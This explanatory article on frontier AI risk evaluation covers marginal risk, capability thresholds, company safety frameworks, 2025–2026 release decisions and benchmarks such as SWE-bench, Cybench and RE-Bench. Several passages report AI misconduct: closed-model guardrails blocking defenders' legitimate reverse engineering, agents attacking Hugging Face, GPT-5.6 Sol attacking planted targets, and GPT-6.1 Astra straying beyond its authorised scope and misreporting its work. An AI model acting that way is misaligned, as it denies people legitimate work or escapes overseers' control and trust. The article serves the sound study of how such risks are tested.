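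Needless safeguards also do damage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus mistook its reverse engineering for an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. This damage, N, can be large for defenders in an emergency, and treating it as a minor inconvenience in the calculation will lead to too many safeguards.

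### Marginal risk over existing tools

Even a very capable misuser may gain nothing from a new model if equally good help is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessors should measure marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. They propose that an assessor should:

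1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. produce evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this framework to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They argued that these six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but did not claim that the studies were wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. Open models added considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of real people without consent, because they made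 this easy for non-experts.

This criticism has affected risk testing. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it. A worst-case tester also has good reason to consider marginal risk, since the most capable misuser would use the best tool available. The appropriate comparison is between what that person could do with and without the new model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this comparison but reports that most evaluations still do not make it systematically.

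Marginal risk is a poor guide on its own. If every developer may release a model that scores up to five points above the best open model, ten releases in a row could each comply and together raise the best available score by 50 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the marginal risk framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

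Marginal risk also changes over time. The 2024 finding on software flaws applied to the models available then, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the balance to shift as abilities and defences changed. If Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 is right, open models now add a good deal more to what attackers can do, although Anthropic also notes that defenders can benefit.

### Can a worst case justify anything?

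Under the rule p > N / (M + N), any probability above zero, however small, justifies the safeguard if M is large enough. Somebody who imagines the end of civilisation can therefore use the rule to demand almost any restriction on almost no evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related argument against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which says that regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. Precautions have risks of their own, so a strict version can forbid both an action and its alternative. For example, withholding a model might leave hospitals without the tool that would have found the flaw in their software.

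The sociologist Lee Clarke defends "possibilistic thinking", which means asking what could happen as well as what will probably happen. He intends it to supplement reasoning about probabilities, so the two positions are less opposed than they sound. Imagining an extreme attack is a good way to find out which tests to run and which defences are missing. Deciding how much to spend on preventing the attack also requires estimating its probability and weighing the cost of prevention against the harm the attack would do.

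Sunstein's objection applies most strongly to the worst-case outcome, because no test establishes its probability. It applies less to the misuser in Wallace and colleagues' study, whose budget and skills critics can dispute and another laboratory can vary. It applies least to forecasts of rare behaviour, which a developer can compare with what happens after release. Keeping the imagined attacker within a stated budget therefore does much to prevent worst-case reasoning from justifying everything.

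A delay or a limited release can be a proportionate response to an uncertain worst case, even when a permanent ban might not be. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company releases its open-weight models in stages and considers whether defenders are ready as well as whether the model is safe.

### Do proxy tests overstate the harm?

Testers cannot ethically have people build a biological weapon, so they rely on proxy tasks such as answering questions about virology. According to Guerra, getting information out of a model is only one small step in an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Wallace and colleagues' biology tests mostly measured harmless proxies for important steps. Even *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*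 (2026), a large study, covered only written attack plans, which 527 non-experts produced and 67 specialists assessed.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and the assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

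Of the 77 participants with access to models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, yet they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The result is less conclusive than the headline figures suggest because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the study assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on other measures. It had a 68.8% success rate at growing cells, compared with 55.3% for the other group, though the difference narrowly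 missed statistical significance. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Proxies can therefore overstate how much a model helps an ordinary novice, and a developer that takes a high virology score to mean the model would make a novice dangerous is probably wrong. Low scores are more dependable. Wallace and colleagues regarded a poor score on their simulated networks as strong evidence that a model lacked skills needed for autonomous attacks, but did not regard a good score as proof of danger. A tester who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger can accept false alarms, provided the proxy does not flag every model.

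The trial also studied the wrong people for a worst-case estimate. Its participants were average novices with four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A more skilled or persistent user might have got much more help, and so might a novice with a better scaffold or a later model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial did make some things easier than in real life, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. A developer using the trial in a risk assessment would do better to start from the upper end of the range, 2.6, than from the central estimate of 1.4, and even the upper figure applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025.

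## Thresholds that tie a test result to a decision

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how much a model helps novices, but a developer cannot act on such a result until someone has decided how much extra help is too much. Developers and regulators call these limits thresholds, but they use the word for an amount of harm, a level of ability and a score on a test. A tester can measure only the score, so the developer has to infer the ability from the score and the harm from the ability.

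### From harm to ability to score

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm (likelihood and severity) that an organisation judges unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

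A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI, for instance, has a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. No benchmark measures that directly, so developers also choose an indicator score, a result they agree beforehand to treat as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. In the worked example, 50% on the hacking challenges was an indicator score for the ability to help a criminal gang lock hospital records.

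Governments also use a cruder measure, the amount of computing that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a useful first filter but a very imperfect guide to danger. It is useful because anyone can estimate it early.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of these measures and the hardest to apply, because estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable. Fixing a risk threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a convenient level of risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds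 for decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk society should bear.

The step from harm to ability can be written as a formula. Let *n* be the number of groups that attempt a biological attack each year, p_0 each group's chance of success without the model, p_1 its chance with the model, and *s* the share of groups that the developer's safeguards keep from getting the model's help. If R is the largest number of additional successful attacks per year that a regulator will accept, then the model is acceptable when

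n × (1 − s) × (p_1 − p_0) ≤ R

Suppose the acceptable risk, R, is one additional attack per 1,000 years and two groups try each year. Without safeguards, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points without exceeding R. If safeguards stop 90% of the groups, the limit rises to 0.5 points, which is why companies pair each level of ability with a set of safeguards. But if 20 groups try each year instead of two, both limits are ten times lower, and nobody knows the number of attempts precisely enough to tell which limits apply.

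No trial could check such a limit directly. If groups without the model succeed once in 10,000 attempts, a trial would need about 22,000 groups with the model and 22,000 without it to reliably detect a rise of 0.05 percentage points. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. Testers therefore measure how much the model helps with individual steps of an attack, which people complete often enough for a trial to detect a difference, and experts judge what that help implies for a whole attack.

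### Designing a test from the decision backwards

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a security company later renamed Irregular, recommends that the tester first identify the decision that the test will inform. The tester then identifies the threat model, the critical ability that the threat depends on, and the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. In many tests, the tester instead starts with an existing set of tasks and then looks for a use for the score.

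Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official deciding whether to allow deployment of an AI system, who worries about attacks on critical infrastructure over the next year. The official is concerned about insiders, specifically software developers at a power plant or water company who have no security training. These developers can already write programs and know their employer's systems, so testing the AI system's general programming or its ability to gather information about the target would add little. They probably cannot move between machines inside the network while continuing to run malicious code, so that is the critical ability to test. The suggested threshold is that the AI system can do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

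Gekker and colleagues also describe where to look for a critical ability. It may be a bottleneck that stops attackers now, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets an attacker operate at a much larger scale.

They set three requirements for a capability threshold:

1. It must be reasonably convenient to measure.
2. It must correspond closely to the threat model, so that there is a good reason to think that a model above the threshold makes the harm more likely.
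3. It must be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it.

Gekker and colleagues place most weight on the third requirement because they want people to argue about the threshold while designing the test and have little left to dispute once the results arrive. The requirements can conflict. A multiple-choice virology exam is convenient and easy to resolve but corresponds only loosely to making a weapon. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful help to a novice" corresponds closely to the threat, but two experts could look at the same results and disagree about what is meaningful. The advice comes from practice, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not yet validated it.

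Starting from the decision also reveals tests that cannot affect it, because no possible result would change the decision. In the earlier example about the consequences of errors, the developer should have added the safeguard whether the model passed or failed. The test may have been sound as a measurement, but the developer could have skipped it and done the same thing.

A test also has no influence if every new model gets full marks or if the developer would release the model whatever the score. A tester can check for this beforehand by writing down what the developer will do at each possible result. If the action is always the same, the tester needs a harder or more sensitive test, or needs to use the test for a different decision, such as how closely to monitor the model.

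### Allowing for the time until the next test

Developers test at intervals, and a model that is below a threshold today may have a successor above it before anyone tests again. The developer therefore has to compare the threshold with the ability it expects at the time of the next test. If *m* is the measured time horizon, *a* an allowance for better elicitation, *t* the number of months until the next test and *d* the doubling time in months, then

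projected horizon = m × a × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 2 hours and thinks that better elicitation could make it 1.5 times as long. Horizons are doubling every 4 months, and the next test is 6 months away. The projection is

2 × 1.5 × 2^(6/4) = 3 × 2.83 ≈ 8.5 hours

If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 8 hours, it has to prepare them now, although the measured value is only a quarter of the threshold. Alternatively, it could test two weeks earlier. The projection reaches 8 hours after about 5.7 months, so the earlier test would keep the projected value just below the threshold. By the same projection, any measurement above about 1.9 hours should prompt one of these responses.

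The result depends heavily on the inputs. With an allowance of 1.25 the projection falls to 7.1 hours, and with a doubling time of 5 months it falls to 6.9, so with either change the developer would not have to apply the safeguards. The allowance could also be far too small. AISI's larger token budget lengthened the frontier time horizon about sevenfold, so a developer that measured 2 hours under a tight token limit could already be past the threshold. The measurement is also uncertain, and if the true horizon could be anywhere from 1 to 4 hours, the projection runs from 4.2 to 17 hours. A developer that chooses which end of the range to use only after seeing the result can reach whichever conclusion it prefers.

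The growth term applies to a developer that keeps training. A model that nobody retrains improves only through better elicitation, so the relevant figure for releasing this model is 3 hours. The figure for developing its successors for six months without another test is 8.5 hours.

### What the companies and the EU have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including full elicitation, a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy. The policies differ widely in how firmly they tie a test result to an action.

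#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers three fields and defines two levels in each.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
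| Cybersecurity | automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

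Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified them. The 2021 and 2024 baselines are fixed, so small increases from one model to the next cannot add up unnoticed, whereas they can under marginal risk.

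OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", its name for indicator scores, and follows up with expert testing or laboratory studies where it wants more evidence. For the automated tests, it uses the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, not only the scores, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

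OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI is revising the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to extend it across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes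 a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy originally worked similarly. Each level of ability had matching safeguards, and the company pledged to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on published reports on its models' risks and on a public plan for improving its safeguards. Such reports can inform outsiders, but they commit the company to much less than a rule requiring it to stop training after a given test result.

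#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly allows for the time between tests. It sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels, and a test result at that threshold suggests that the model could reach the level before the next round of testing. In the projection example, 8 hours corresponds to the critical level and 1.9 hours to the alert threshold. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels, but not the level itself. An alert prompts preparation and closer testing, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the developer had to withhold the model.

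#### The EU code of practice

Developers of the most capable models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer that signs the code defines its own measurable tiers of risk, keeps a safety margin, elicits its models' capabilities thoroughly enough to match realistic attackers, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or new integrations increase the risk.

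The code requires developers to have thresholds but lets them choose most of the values. Six months between reports is also a long time if abilities double every four months, because the projected horizon then grows 2.8-fold.

### What settled seven decisions

| Decision | Date | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | precaution |
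| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry | July 2025 | precaution |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | precaution |
| Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | judgement about its hacking ability |
| OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | August to September 2026 | precaution, then expert assessment |
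| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | judgement about its behaviour |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | announced November 2026 | judgement that its safeguards were not good enough |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the threshold at which its policy required those safeguards. It had not established that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It lacked definitive evidence that either model reached its High capability threshold, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

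In these three cases, test scores had risen so far that the companies could no longer use them to argue that the models were safe, although the scores did not prove the models dangerous either. A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" an ability is requiring evidence of safety rather than waiting for evidence of danger. This can be justified when mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one would do more harm than mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one.

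Anthropic's policy had no formal cybersecurity threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to reach. The company judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. It said its scaling policy had not required this. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, this decision was among the biggest sacrifices in the table, and no predefined score triggered it.

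#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to following the procedure in a framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the level.

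Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using many fewer tokens, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

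The perfect score could not establish that Astra was Critical. Memorised solutions could have inflated it, and the benchmark tested known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments came much closer to the threshold's definition but still left room for judgement, because the threshold requires the ability to break into "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples came from browser software and one operating system.

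It is less clear how far OpenAI followed the rule to halt development. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but it continued smaller runs under tighter controls. The pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was due to the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. When Astra did, the company applied the existing definitions, and four weeks later it was still working on rules for training.

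#### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its work. She described a trade-off between stopping at every obstacle, which makes a model lazy, and never stopping, which may lead it to go where it has no permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors.

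This decision concerned what the model tended to do, whereas the levels in the *Preparedness Framework* concern what a model can do. OpenAI evidently tested the model's behaviour against some standard, but Jain's statement did not specify it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether a later model passed because it behaved better or because the standard changed.

Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks from November. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and the security of its weights. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused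 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He did not cite a test result. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and the delay nine months later was voluntary.

On the published evidence, none of the seven companies' decisions followed automatically from a score crossing a predefined line. But the table contains only decisions to restrict a model or slow down, and scores probably settle many routine cases. When a new model scores below every indicator, for example, OpenAI's advisory group can conclude that it is not High and recommend no further action, and the release attracts little attention. Companies rely on judgement when a score is near a threshold, where the stakes are highest.

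### Moving thresholds and saturated tests

Critics argue that a threshold gives little protection if a company can change it as a model approaches it. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a source of catastrophic risk, but Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the 2025 version no longer did. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. OpenAI has also reworded its "high" cybersecurity level. In 2023, the level referred to valuable exploits against well-defended targets. The 2025 version refers to removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, including attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is hard to tell whether this made the level easier or harder to reach, so a model that OpenAI assessed in 2024 can't readily be compared with one it assessed in 2026.

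Other critics object to the framework's content. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but "underspecified", because its sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only named, measurable threats. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions make a threshold easier to test, but they exclude any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

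A test can also saturate. Once a model scores 100%, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one, so its later results can't change a decision. The developer can build a harder test, as OpenAI did with its test on recent V8 flaws, but models may saturate that one too. It can also rely on experts, who take longer and may disagree, or accept that the model is dangerous and test the safeguards instead.

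OpenAI has largely taken the last course with Astra. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also placed tempting security targets in a simulated copy of the test environment from the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a clear improvement, but being safer than its predecessor does not establish that Astra is safe enough. Under its own framework, OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it announced the 91.5% without the threshold. A determined attacker would keep trying requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

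The developers can reply that judgement has so far mostly made them more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 and early 2026 before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous, and a strict rule based on scores might have let them wait. The precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits limiting Astra's hacking abilities will also stop some organisations from using it to repair their own systems.

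Developers can also defend revising the thresholds. They wrote the early frameworks before seeing models near the dangerous levels, so parts of those frameworks were bound to be wrong. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and needed solutions across society, and it continued to prohibit political manipulation under other rules. METR lists a procedure for updates among the common features of safety policies.

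This reply is convincing about the need for judgement but less convincing about who should exercise it. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits in advance partly because this prevents motivated reasoning, and a company is most likely to reason that way when a threshold is about to delay a valuable product. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, because outsiders could see neither the original starting date nor the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger concedes that there probably was a delay, since Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

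Both companies accept that outsiders need some role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI made the agreements under political pressure and partly to meet commitments it had made to the White House.

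Access lets evaluators find problems but does not oblige the company to act on them. Amodei has proposed a law that, as Mathur describes it, would have government agencies or licensed testers examine new models and let regulators block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. It would also bar companies from training or deploying models above specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator would face the same saturated tests and need the same expert judgement, but it would not lose revenue by deciding that a model had crossed a threshold.

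## Sorting real tests by the three marks

When a score is close to a threshold, companies rely on judgement, and many of these scores come from a few well-known tests. Nine of these tests cover programming, office work, hacking, weapons knowledge and AI research. Some builders designed their tests with danger in mind and others did not, but several of the tests have been used both to assess danger and for other purposes.

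### How the nine tests work

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to measure progress towards models that are more practical and autonomous at real software work. They collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with suitable tests. A model succeeds if its own change makes the failing tests pass without breaking anything else.

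A year later, 93 software developers checked 1,699 of these tasks for OpenAI. Three developers looked at each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They rejected 68.3%, mostly because the tests could fail a correct solution or the problem description was too vague. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the work as part of the company's Preparedness Framework and thanks its Preparedness team, the group responsible for catastrophic risk, for its support.

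Two months later, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, into tasks for agents. An agent has 24 hours to build a predictive model, and its score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entrants. Chan and colleagues built the test to understand the risk that automated engineers will speed up AI research. Ten of its 12 authors also worked on SWE-bench Verified, so the Preparedness team was probably connected to this project too.

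*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. The researchers withheld the answers to 300 questions to run a leaderboard.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions and graded each by how long the fastest human team had needed, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. It aimed to help policymakers and developers reduce the risk of attacks, and to find out whether agents could help defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems.

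*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions measure what a model knows. Researchers can also use them to check whether "unlearning", a way of removing knowledge from a trained model, has worked.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR) contains seven AI research tasks, such as making code run faster on specialised chips. Sixty-one human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions as the AI agents. METR built it to get early warning that AI could take over the work of AI researchers.

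METR's time horizon combines many tasks, RE-Bench's among them, into one number. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the horizon at a 50% success rate and *k* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its horizon at an 80% success rate is one hour. It also succeeds on about 98% of four-minute tasks. A model with twice the horizon succeeds on about 99% of them, so short tasks can hardly tell the two apart, and an estimate for a strong model depends on a few long ones. According to METR's *Progress Report*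 (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated.

AISI commissioned "The Last Ones" as a more realistic test of hacking. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build its simulated networks, according to an AISI testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The agent has to steal data from a company's protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates 20.

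| Test | Built by | Stated purpose | Elicitation effort | Worst-case framing | Linked decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Princeton and Chicago researchers | measure progress on real software work | moderate: simple file search, plus two models fine-tuned for the task | none | none |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI with SWE-bench's creators | track autonomy reliably for the Preparedness Framework | moderate: several public scaffolds, one run each | partial: concern about underestimating models | evidence for a "medium" autonomy rating |
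| MLE-bench | OpenAI | understand the risk of faster AI research | considerable: three scaffolds, repeated attempts, runs of up to 100 hours | partial: research outpacing safety work | suggested for three companies' policies |
| GAIA | Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT | measure progress towards general assistants | little, by design | none | none |
| Cybench | Stanford University | measure hacking ability for attack and defence | moderate: four scaffolds for the two best models | partial: attackers in general | none of its own; government institutes later used it in pre-release tests |
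| WMDP | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners | measure and remove hazardous knowledge | little: multiple-choice questions | strong: questions written from threat models | none |
| RE-Bench | METR | early warning of automated AI research | considerable: two scaffolds, best of several runs | strong: full automation | meant to leave time for safeguards |
| Time horizon | METR | track how long a task agents can complete | considerable: METR's own scaffolds, checked against commercial ones | indirect | informs METR's assessments |
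| The Last Ones | AISI with SpecterOps | measure multi-step attacks | large token budget, plain scaffold | strong, but the network has no defenders | advice to organisations |

None of the nine tests includes a requirement to act at a particular score. SWE-bench Verified comes closest, but the requirement is in OpenAI's framework.

### Elicitation effort

A company's marketing team that wants first place on a leaderboard might spend three months improving prompts, adding tools and repeating attempts. It may do as much elicitation as a careful risk tester without any thought of danger. Something similar has happened on GAIA. *Long Term Memory* (2024) describes a system that combined two OpenAI models, four tools and a router that decided whether a question needed the web, and reports that the system took first place on the test questions with 40.53%. Mialon and colleagues had intended people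 to put the questions to a model directly, so that the set-up would make little difference, but a public leaderboard rewards the work they hoped to exclude.

Jimenez and colleagues also did some elicitation. An open model they wanted to include kept returning placeholder text, so they fine-tuned two versions of it on 19,000 software problems from other projects. Neither version solved more than 0.70% of the tasks, but a risk tester would make the same kind of effort. Elicitation effort alone therefore does not make a test a risk test.

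The marketing team can use a prompt that helps only on GAIA-style questions, because it raises the model's leaderboard score, but the risk tester wants gains that an attacker could reproduce on a real target.

Heavy elicitation is not always necessary either. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test. If a small new model scores 2% with a basic prompt, and further elicitation raised earlier models' scores by far less than 48 points, the developer can reasonably stop testing. But someone had to do that elicitation on the earlier models for the developer to know how large the gain could be.

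A better scaffold can raise a model's score tenfold. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of MLE-bench's competitions with one general-purpose scaffold and in 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, OpenAI found that published scores for GPT-4 ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. A developer who set a threshold of 25% and tested with the early scaffold would have concluded that GPT-4 was far below it.

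The Cyber Weapon Index, from the consulting firm Booz Allen, scored 18 models on how far each could get through an intrusion into a company network. Only Claude Mythos completed it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm then gave a model ranked 15th a program designed for attacks, and that model matched the leader. The index was meant to measure danger, but its first ranking was a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

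So a risk test needs a defensible estimate of the elicitation gap. Evaluators can get one by working hard to elicit the model's capabilities or by using good records from similar models. A benchmark that only ranks models can often do without this estimate.
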